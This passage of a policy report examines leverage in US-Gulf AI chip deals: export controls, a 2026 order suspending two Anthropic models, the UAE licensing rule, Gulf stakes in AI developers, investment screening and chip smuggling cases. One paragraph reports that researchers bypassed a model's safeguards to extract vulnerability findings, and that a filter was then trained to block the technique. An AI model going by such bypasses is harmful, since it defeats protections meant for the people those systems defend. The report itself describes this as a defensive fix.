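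Raymond Vernon's "obsolescing bargain", from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), predicts that leverage shifts to the host government after a foreign company invests. A mining company gets good terms beforehand because it can still invest elsewhere. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the host government can raise taxes or demand part ownership. If Vernon is right, Gulf governments will ask more of Microsoft and Oracle once their chips are in place. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including servers, the 400,000 chips a year reserved for American companies under the preliminary UAE agreement would put $20 billion of American property under the host's jurisdiction every year. The theory does not apply to the chips that G42 buys for itself, because G42 has already paid Nvidia for them.

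Vernon's theory fits a data centre less well than a mine, because a host country that forces worse terms on the owner may not get the next generation of chips. Stephen Kobrin tested the theory on factories in 1987 and found little sign of an obsolescing bargain in high-technology industries, where companies kept bringing in technology that the host could not get on its own.

### What each side can threaten

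| Party | Threat | When the other side would feel it | Main cost of carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Stop new chips | At the next planned delivery | Lost sales, if no other buyer wants the chips |
| Supplier | Stop spare parts | Over months, as parts fail | Other customers doubt the warranty |
| Supplier | Stop software updates | Over months or years | Customers elsewhere look for other software |
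| Supplier | Suspend cloud service | Within minutes | Lost revenue, and possible retaliation against staff and buildings |
| Supplier | Withdraw AI models | Within minutes | Lost revenue, and users move to open-weight models |
| Host | Freeze payments | Within weeks or months | Lawsuits, and worse terms on later contracts |
| Host | Turn to China | Over years for a large order | Loss of American chips, with too few Chinese ones to replace them |
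| Host | Seize the hardware | At once | No new chips or support, and frightened investors |

The United States would currently lose little by stopping new chip shipments to the Gulf, because demand exceeds supply and Nvidia could sell those chips elsewhere. In a glut, Nvidia would lose the sales, and its executives would lobby hard against the cut-off.

Chips that a Gulf company owns and runs would keep working without updates, although the operator would miss security fixes and might struggle to run the newest models. Breakdowns are a more immediate problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 6 percent of the chips a year. Technicians can often restart a faulty chip or take parts from another machine, so the share lost permanently would be smaller.

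A host government would gain less by seizing a data center than by seizing one of the mines Vernon described. An American operator could lock the accounts and delete the encryption keys before it lost control of the building. The host would get the processors but not the customers' data or the closed models that ran on them. Freezing payments would be easier to reverse than seizing the data center, and it would hurt more if American AI companies had come to rely on Gulf investment.

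Most of these threats are too large for ordinary disputes. Washington is unlikely to cut off a defence partner's chips because one Emirati company hired a Chinese contractor, and Abu Dhabi is unlikely to seize a data centre over a late delivery. Officials on both sides therefore value smaller threats, such as delaying a single shipment by a few weeks.

### A cut-off after three annual shipments

Suppose a Gulf company receives 100,000 of the newest AI chips each year for three years, and Washington then stops all deliveries, while a competitor elsewhere keeps buying 100,000 chips a year. Suppose also that every chip works for five years and that each year's chips do 50 percent more work than the previous year's. That rate is within the range of Nvidia's recent progress. Between the H100 of 2022 and the GB300 of 2025, performance per chip rose by about 36 percent a year in 8-bit arithmetic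 and 56 percent a year in total processing performance.

The first shipment counts as 100,000 units of computing power, the second as 150,000 and the third as 225,000, for a total of 475,000.

| Year | Company cut off after year 3 (units) | Competitor (units) | Company's total as a share of competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 475,000 | 475,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 475,000 | 813,000 | 58% |
| 5 | 475,000 | 1,319,000 | 36% |
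| 6 | 375,000 | 1,978,000 | 19% |
| 7 | 225,000 | 2,967,000 | 8% |
| 8 | 0 | 4,451,000 | 0% |

By year 5, after two years of missed shipments, the company has about a third of its competitor's computing power. Most of that gap comes from the missed shipments themselves. Even if chips did not improve, the company would have only 60 percent as much computing power as its competitor. If chips improved by 36 percent a year instead of 50, it would have 41 percent.

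For two years, however, the company can run everything it ran before. A ministry that uses the chips to answer citizens' questions would hardly notice the cut-off at first, and would have time to find another supplier or wait for another American president. A company trying to train frontier models would stop being competitive almost at once. The threat of a cut-off therefore puts much more pressure on the Gulf's ambitions in frontier AI than on its existing services.

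The last rows are probably too pessimistic for the company. An owner that couldn't buy new chips would run its old ones for more than five years, and better open-weight models would let it do more with the same hardware.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Washington used its fastest form of leverage in June 2026, though apparently not to gain anything from a foreign government. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

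Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models kept working.

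The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

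This fits Farrell and Newman's theory closely. One letter to a company in California cut off users on every continent within hours, regardless of who owned the chips or where they were. But the order was a security measure, and Washington asked no foreign government to change its behaviour, so the episode can't show whether the threat of losing a model would make one do so. The order also cut off American customers, so repeating it would hurt the United States too unless AI companies learn to separate foreign users from domestic ones.

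The legal basis for the order is much less settled than that for chip controls. According to Mayer Brown, three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software, without transfer of technology or source code, as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that the department had often sent such letters about particular buyers in China, but never one this broad.

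However, Washington can keep this leverage even if a court rules against the June order, as long as companies cooperate voluntarily. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

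### Allied and Gulf reactions

The order angered European politicians with very different politics. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists both Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of President Emmanuel Macron's party, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. Macron told other G7 leaders that the American reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, as infrastructure that others can unplug. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

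Britain and the EU also lobbied for exemptions to regain their access, and Washington reportedly refused the British request, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that European and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which also came up at the G7. The Europeans talked about building alternatives, but their immediate request was for an exception, which is how Hirschman would expect a dependent partner to behave.

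The Gulf reaction was much quieter. Developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost the models like everyone else, according to tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide*, but Gulf governments do not appear to have criticised the order in public. A month earlier, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, had said his country was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging" (Essaid, 2026, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*).

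The silence of Gulf governments is weak evidence of what they think privately. In June the UAE was still waiting for most of its chips, and by one account its leaders were increasingly frustrated with Washington over the delays. A government in that position has a good reason not to complain about losing a chatbot for two weeks. Hirschman's theory would explain the silence, but it is also possible that the governments were not concerned.

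### Whether using leverage weakens it

Critics of the June order argue that a state loses leverage by using it, because other states start looking for alternatives. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone can be enough to make states seek alternatives. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

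Hirschman reached a similar view in 1978, when he criticised his earlier book for treating dependence as permanent. He argued that a small country pays much closer attention to its relationship with a large one than the large one does, so it may work harder to escape its dependence.

Escaping dependence can take a long time, though. Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016. During a territorial dispute in 2010, China restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. Yet when China tightened its controls again in 2025, it still had enough leverage to get Washington to suspend some export restrictions of its own.

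The objection is much more convincing for models than for chips. A company can switch to another model in days or weeks, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. CEPA wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. Most data centres that Europe builds in response will need American chips, because China can't make enough and European companies make no comparable ones. Nine days before the order, the EU announced a plan to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. The plan could therefore make the EU more dependent on Nvidia even as it reduces its dependence on American clouds.

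How Washington used its power probably did more damage than its decision to use it. It published no criteria and at first exempted no allies. A threat changes behaviour only if the other side knows how to avoid the penalty, and no European government could have avoided this one. Allies had a reason to leave but could not secure their access by cooperating. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same government was loosening controls on chips for China.

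### The legal reach of American operators

Chip controls give Washington power over future deliveries. Washington can also affect chips already installed abroad by giving orders to the American companies that run data centres there.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far this legal authority extends. They searched 193 countries for data centre projects and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They recorded who operated each project and used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

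| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's own | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but most of the largest ones. To get a worldwide figure, Richardson and colleagues used another source's estimate that 54 percent of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. American authority would then cover 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent of the total.

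That figure is very rough. It counts every project with an unknown operator as outside American reach. If American companies operated the same share of those projects as of the rest, the figure would be nearly 89 percent. Public sources also miss many data centres in China, and including them would lower the figure. The data mix ordinary data centres with AI ones and stop in 2024, before the Gulf deals. Epoch AI's newer estimates put 72 percent of AI computing power in the United States and 18 percent outside both the United States and China. If American companies operate 56 percent of that 18 percent, American authority covers about 82 percent of the world's AI computing power.

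Richardson and colleagues stress that legal authority is not the same as control. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension. An Emirati court could put similar pressure on an American operator with staff and expensive equipment in the country. Washington can act quickly through operators, but the host country can also punish them.

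The terms of each deal determine how much of this leverage Washington has. American companies would run up to four-fifths of the chips under the preliminary UAE agreement and two-thirds under the Qatar deal. Humain, a Saudi company, is to own and operate everything in its project with Nvidia, so Washington would have little leverage there except over future chips, parts and software. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where the researchers found both American and Chinese operators.

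### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department gave up much of its control over individual chip shipments to the UAE. The country became the first Arab state in the department's trusted A:5 group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). But an exporter can ship chips there without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on a list of approved buyers in the Federal Register.

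| Approved buyers | Advanced chips without a licence | Easier access to some military and dual-use goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies or contractors working for its agencies. Aleria, a private Emirati company that received its first Nvidia chips in May, is not on the July list, so its later orders would still need licences. Other companies can apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. MGX, the Emirati investment company, has been promised favourable review but still needs a licence for each export.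 Even approved buyers remain subject to the general bans on certain uses and users.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the rule gave away valuable leverage for very little. Earlier licences came with security and reporting conditions, and the department reportedly used them to press the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. G42 can now buy any number of chips without those conditions. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The US government also knows less about what happens to the chips, which weakens the panopticon effect as well as the chokepoint.

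Some Emirati and American officials present the change differently. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said it would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), though his company is one of the main beneficiaries. The department credits the UAE with effective export controls and keeps an officer in the country to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

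Under the rule, the department gives up leverage in small disputes but keeps some in large ones. It expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, each of which would have been a chance to ask a question, add a condition or delay a shipment. Its main alternative now is to remove a company from the list, which it can do quickly because the law does not require notice or public comment before it changes these rules. But publicly removing a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser would cause a diplomatic crisis, so the department cannot easily threaten to do so over anything minor.

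G42 and Core42 are in a weaker position than the others because Washington can let their approval lapse. It expires 270 days after the rule took effect unless they become American companies or win a new approval. At the rate in the preliminary agreement, G42 could import about 74,000 chips before then, but the cut-off example suggests that such a stockpile would sustain it for only a few years.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that nobody has defined what becoming an American company means. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to them. If Americans took control, Washington would gain the same authority over G42 that it has over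 Microsoft, including over G42's projects abroad, and the UAE would have traded some control of its leading AI company for a secure supply of chips. If G42 only registered a parent company in Delaware and its present owners kept control, American courts would gain some power over it, but Abu Dhabi would still choose its leaders.

Vernon's theory doesn't explain why the UAE won these terms. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by July, so the UAE had very little American capital to use as leverage. Just Security suggests other reasons, including Emirati support in the war with Iran, the wish to revive stalled investments and the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner. Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably ask for the same terms, and Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other partners.

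The claim that leverage has only changed form is harder to defend for the open-ended approval of Emirati government agencies. If G42 lost its status in April, the defence ministry could still import advanced chips without a licence. It might have to run them itself, though, because the approval excludes its contractors.

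## What Gulf investment in American AI buys

The chip deals send hardware to the Gulf and are supposed to bring capital back. Sacks hoped this capital would strengthen American AI, while Chavez warned of the companies becoming dependent on it. Which of these happens depends on how much capital has arrived, what rights came with it, and whether the companies could have raised it elsewhere.

### Pledges and spending

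The largest figures are pledges. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that the UAE has committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and that Saudi Arabia has pledged up to $1 trillion. Both pledges cover far more than AI, and both are hard to believe in full. The Emirati pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output, and the Saudi pledge is close to a full year of Saudi output.

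Official figures don't always separate pledges from money spent. The July 2026 rule that eased chip exports put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register, without giving a basis for the figure. Japan, the largest direct investor, had only about $800 billion there in 2024. The Emirati total may include shares and bonds held by sovereign funds, or part of the pledge.

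Actual AI spending is much smaller than the Emirati pledge implies. MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, closed a $49 billion AI fund in July 2026. 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, cites a Bloomberg report that MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, about 7 percent of the pledge's implied annual rate. Abu Dhabi also directs more capital than it puts in, because MGX raised some of the fund from outside investors, including foreign pension funds (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

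The UAE also agreed in May 2025 to build, finance or invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's summary of the agreement. Press reports later that year described the commitment as a dollar-for-dollar match. Lawfare proposed a different match, with Gulf funding for AI infrastructure in America equal to American AI investment in the Gulf.

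At roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips, matching the whole 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would cost $200 billion, and matching the 200 megawatts of buildings completed so far would cost about $8 billion. It also matters whether buying existing data centres counts as matching. MGX and its partners, including BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought the American company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion, then committed $5 billion more to expand it. The purchase itself added no computing power, but the expansion would, as would any new construction the sellers fund with their proceeds.

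### Stakes in the AI developers

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX has shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, invested in three successive Anthropic funding rounds, according to Zawya. The companies publish the size of each round but rarely what each investor paid.

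| Round | Total raised | Gulf state-backed investors | Known or reported Gulf amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA | Undisclosed |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, QIA, Humain | $3 billion from Humain |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX, QIA | Hundreds of millions from MGX |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX, QIA | Undisclosed |

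An investor can be prominent in a funding round while supplying little of the money. MGX co-led Anthropic's February round, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). But Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be at most about 3 percent of the final total. MGX also co-led the OpenAI round, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had committed $110 billion of the total, leaving no more than $12 billion for all other investors.

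Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 allows an estimate of MGX's stake. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6 percent of the company, so Anthropic had about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.3 trillion at that price. MGX's gain alone equals 1.5 percent of Anthropic's value. If MGX paid $10 billion for its shares, which is probably too high, its stake would be about 2.3 percent. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

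xAI has relied more on the Gulf. Humain's $3 billion equals 15 percent of the January round, before counting MGX and QIA. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, in which the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's company and private office hold 0.63 percent, worth up to $10.5 billion by the estimate in The Circuit's *Gulf wealth funds poised to profit from Anthropic, SpaceX IPOs*. That is mainly a private fortune, which the Saudi government may influence but does not manage as it does Humain.

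The Gulf's total share is larger than these direct stakes. Phenomenal World notes that a subsidiary of the Saudi sovereign wealth fund has backed venture capital firms that invest in AI companies, such as Coatue and Andreessen Horowitz. Coatue co-led Anthropic's May round. An investor in a venture capital fund receives part of the profits, but the fund's managers normally choose the companies and vote the shares.

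### What American screening blocks

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Under a 2018 law, it can also review smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The law covers these stakes if they give the investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. CFIUS can approve a deal, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it.

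A passive investor has none of those rights and invests only for the return. A controlling investor can decide important matters for the company, and may need much less than half of the shares to do so. Screening tightly restricts control and access to technology but barely limits several other benefits.

| Possible gain | How an investor gets it | Can CFIUS usually review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Owning shares | No, if the stake is passive |
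| Financial information | Reports to shareholders | No |
| Technical information | Special access rights | Yes |
| Influence over decisions | Board seat, observer or special voting rights | Yes |
| Priority for computing or models | A separate commercial contract | Usually not |
| Political goodwill | Being known as a large investor | No |

The most important gap in investment screening is priority access to computing. An AI company could take a passive investment from a Gulf fund and separately agree to rent a Gulf data centre or give a Gulf ministry early access to its models. Export controls might restrict that separate agreement, but investment screening would normally miss it. Humain, for instance, has invested in xAI and is its partner in a planned Saudi data centre. Its stake may have helped it win xAI as a tenant, although xAI also needed the computing power.

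CFIUS generally has no authority over a foreign company that builds a new data centre, unless the site is near a military base or another sensitive location. Much of the matching investment could therefore go ahead without a review. The Gulf states have sought faster reviews, and President Trump has promised them to investors from partner countries that keep their distance from America's adversaries.

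Anthropic's structure limits shareholders' power more than the law does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust generally chooses most of the directors. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. If MGX owns 2 percent of Anthropic and all its shares carry votes, it has about 1.4 percent of the votes, which gives it essentially no power over the company.

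### Anthropic's reasons for taking the money

*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024. An Emirati firm nevertheless became a shareholder that year by buying part of the stake held by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED published his message in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*.

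Amodei argued that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He said the investment would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted the investment to be "purely financial" and still opposed building large training clusters in the region, since they would give its governments control of something AI companies need.

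Amodei also conceded to critics in the memo that he expected the hope of future investment to give Gulf governments some soft power. He planned to take what money he could get without other commitments and refuse if they asked for more. This plan is reasonable for a company with other sources of money, but much harder to follow for one that needs the next payment to survive.

Critics saw the change as a retreat. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* pointed out that Amodei had earlier argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, objected that Anthropic published a paper in May 2026 about the dangers of authoritarian AI without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. This is a fair criticism of what the paper disclosed,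 but it isn't evidence that Abu Dhabi has influenced Anthropic's decisions.

### How replaceable the money is

A company that sells new shares to a Gulf fund keeps the cash even if the fund later becomes hostile. The fund can sell its shares to someone else, which may lower their price, but its main threat is to stay out of the next funding round. Its influence therefore depends on how easily the company could raise that money from others.

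In 2026 AI companies could easily have replaced Gulf investors. They raised $416.6 billion in the first half of the year, according to Ya Libnan, and the $10 billion MGX planned for a whole year equals 2.4 percent of that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its listing raised another $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares to technology companies brought in $26 billion. Gulf News reports that investors ordered almost seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered. Investors often inflate their orders for a popular listing, but even if only half of that demand was real, Anthropic could have replaced MGX many times over.

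Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money therefore looks weaker in hindsight. But he made it before the company's value rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion the following May, and he could not have counted on so many other investors. The Gulf funds may also have helped attract those investors by committing early.

Other funding can come with stricter terms. Broadcom, which supplies chips to Anthropic, agreed to fund up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip costs through notes at 9 percent interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The interest compounds, so an unpaid balance would double in about eight years. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A passive Gulf shareholder that wants only a profit is attractive by comparison.

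The companies could also become much more dependent on Gulf money in a downturn. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts all of the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon at least $231 billion of this over the next decade, even if it does not use their computing. If revenue fell and raising money on the stock market became harder, an investor with $10 billion to spend could ask for a great deal in return. OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly trying to raise $50 billion or more from Gulf funds in early 2026, which suggests that the larger developers already considered Gulf money a significant source of funding.

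For now, Amazon and Google have more leverage over Anthropic than any Gulf state does. They supply much of its computing power, and cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If either company withdrew, Anthropic would lose chips and customers as well as an investor.

Investment ties the Gulf to American success only to a point. MGX's $20 billion gain gives Abu Dhabi a reason to want Anthropic to do well, but that gain is small next to the well over $1.5 trillion that the emirate's sovereign funds manage. MGX also backs a French project with Mistral that could reach 3 gigawatts, so it would profit if some customers left American AI for a European alternative. It can also eventually sell listed shares more easily than it could sell a half-built data centre.

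Investment in America also gives Washington power over the investor. The United States froze Iranian assets in 1979 and, with its allies, much of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. A Gulf government with tens of billions of dollars in American companies would have to consider the risk of a similar freeze before it seized an American data centre on its own territory. Vernon's obsolescing bargain therefore works in both directions, since each side has expensive property within reach of the other's courts and police.

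### World Liberty Financial

Gulf money has also gone to the president's family. Shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon bought a 49 percent stake, for $500 million, in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the Trump and Witkoff families. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later and reported that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. Steve Witkoff, whose family helped found the company, became the president's Middle East envoy.

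A second transaction came two weeks before the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Phenomenal World describes the $2 billion as money for World Liberty itself. The issuer of a stablecoin holds dollars in reserve and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

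The White House denied any conflict of interest. It said the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that he took no part in business deals that would affect his official duties. Trump said he hadn't known about the 49 percent purchase and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with chips.

The payments came before the chip deals, but the public evidence doesn't show that they caused them. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also won large chip deals without any known stake in World Liberty, though the Trump Organization has property deals in both countries. Unlike either country, the UAE has licence-free access to advanced chips. The payments might help explain this difference, but so might Emirati support in the war with Iran.

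Even without proof of an exchange, the payments make it harder to tell whether the deals serve the United States, because officials who expect to gain privately may accept a deal they would otherwise refuse. In Grieco's formula, a supplier very sensitive to relative gains (k = 3) valued the example deal at −2 and refused it. If its officials also expected a private benefit worth 3 to them, they would value the deal at +1 and accept it, although it would be no better for the country. Analysts often assume that a government accepts a deal because its officials think the country will gain, but Washington's agreement to the Emirati terms is weak evidence that they favour America. The terms have to be judged directly.

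## Whether exported computing power reaches rivals

A chip deal can strengthen the United States against the UAE and still weaken it against China, if enough of the exported computing power ends up working for Chinese companies. It doesn't take much. In the illustrative deal used to compare the two countries' computing power, with the American lead at seven to one, a leak of about 4 percent cancelled the gain. Computing power can reach China in four ways:

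- A buyer in an approved country illegally ships the chips on to China (diversion).
- A Chinese company rents chips in another country over a network (remote access), which American law allowed until November 2026.
- A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips for a data centre outside China.
- Someone steals a model's weights, or the know-how to train one, from a data centre abroad.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

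CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate, which runs to the end of 2025, is much higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents. Both estimates have wide ranges because the evidence is indirect. Reported cases leave out undetected smuggling, and resellers inside China may advertise the same chips more than once.

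Even the low end of Epoch AI's range implies a leak of more than 4 percent. Combining Stanford HAI's world total with Epoch AI's country shares gives about 3.1 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China. If all the smuggled chips passed through those countries, roughly 18 percent of the chips sold there (range 9 to 34 percent) went on to China. The true figure is probably lower, since some chips left directly from the United States and the totals have different dates. But a Gulf deal would still need much tighter controls than the average sale to a third country.

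Criminal cases give a sense of how large individual operations can be:

| Case | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sent from Singapore to Malaysia | $390 million | Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 |
| H100s and H200s handled by a Texas company | At least $160 million | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro servers sold to a Southeast Asian buyer | $2.5 billion | American indictments in March and December 2026 |
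| Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia | $12 billion | Criminal investigation continues |

These values overlap and measure different things, so they can't be added together. The Megaspeed figure covers everything the company reportedly arranged to buy, whether or not it reached China. By mid-November 2026, the government had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

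### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean data centre company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected its premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

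The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down from Nvidia after reports about his ties to Alice Huang. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange the $12 billion in deals. House Democrats have since demanded records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

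On 8 December prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. Their first indictment, in March, had accused a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two others of sending its servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer. The new indictment, announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers on Megaspeed's behalf, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that one defendant owns a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. If prosecutors can prove that, it would support the claim that leaked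 chips have military uses, which is usually hard to document.

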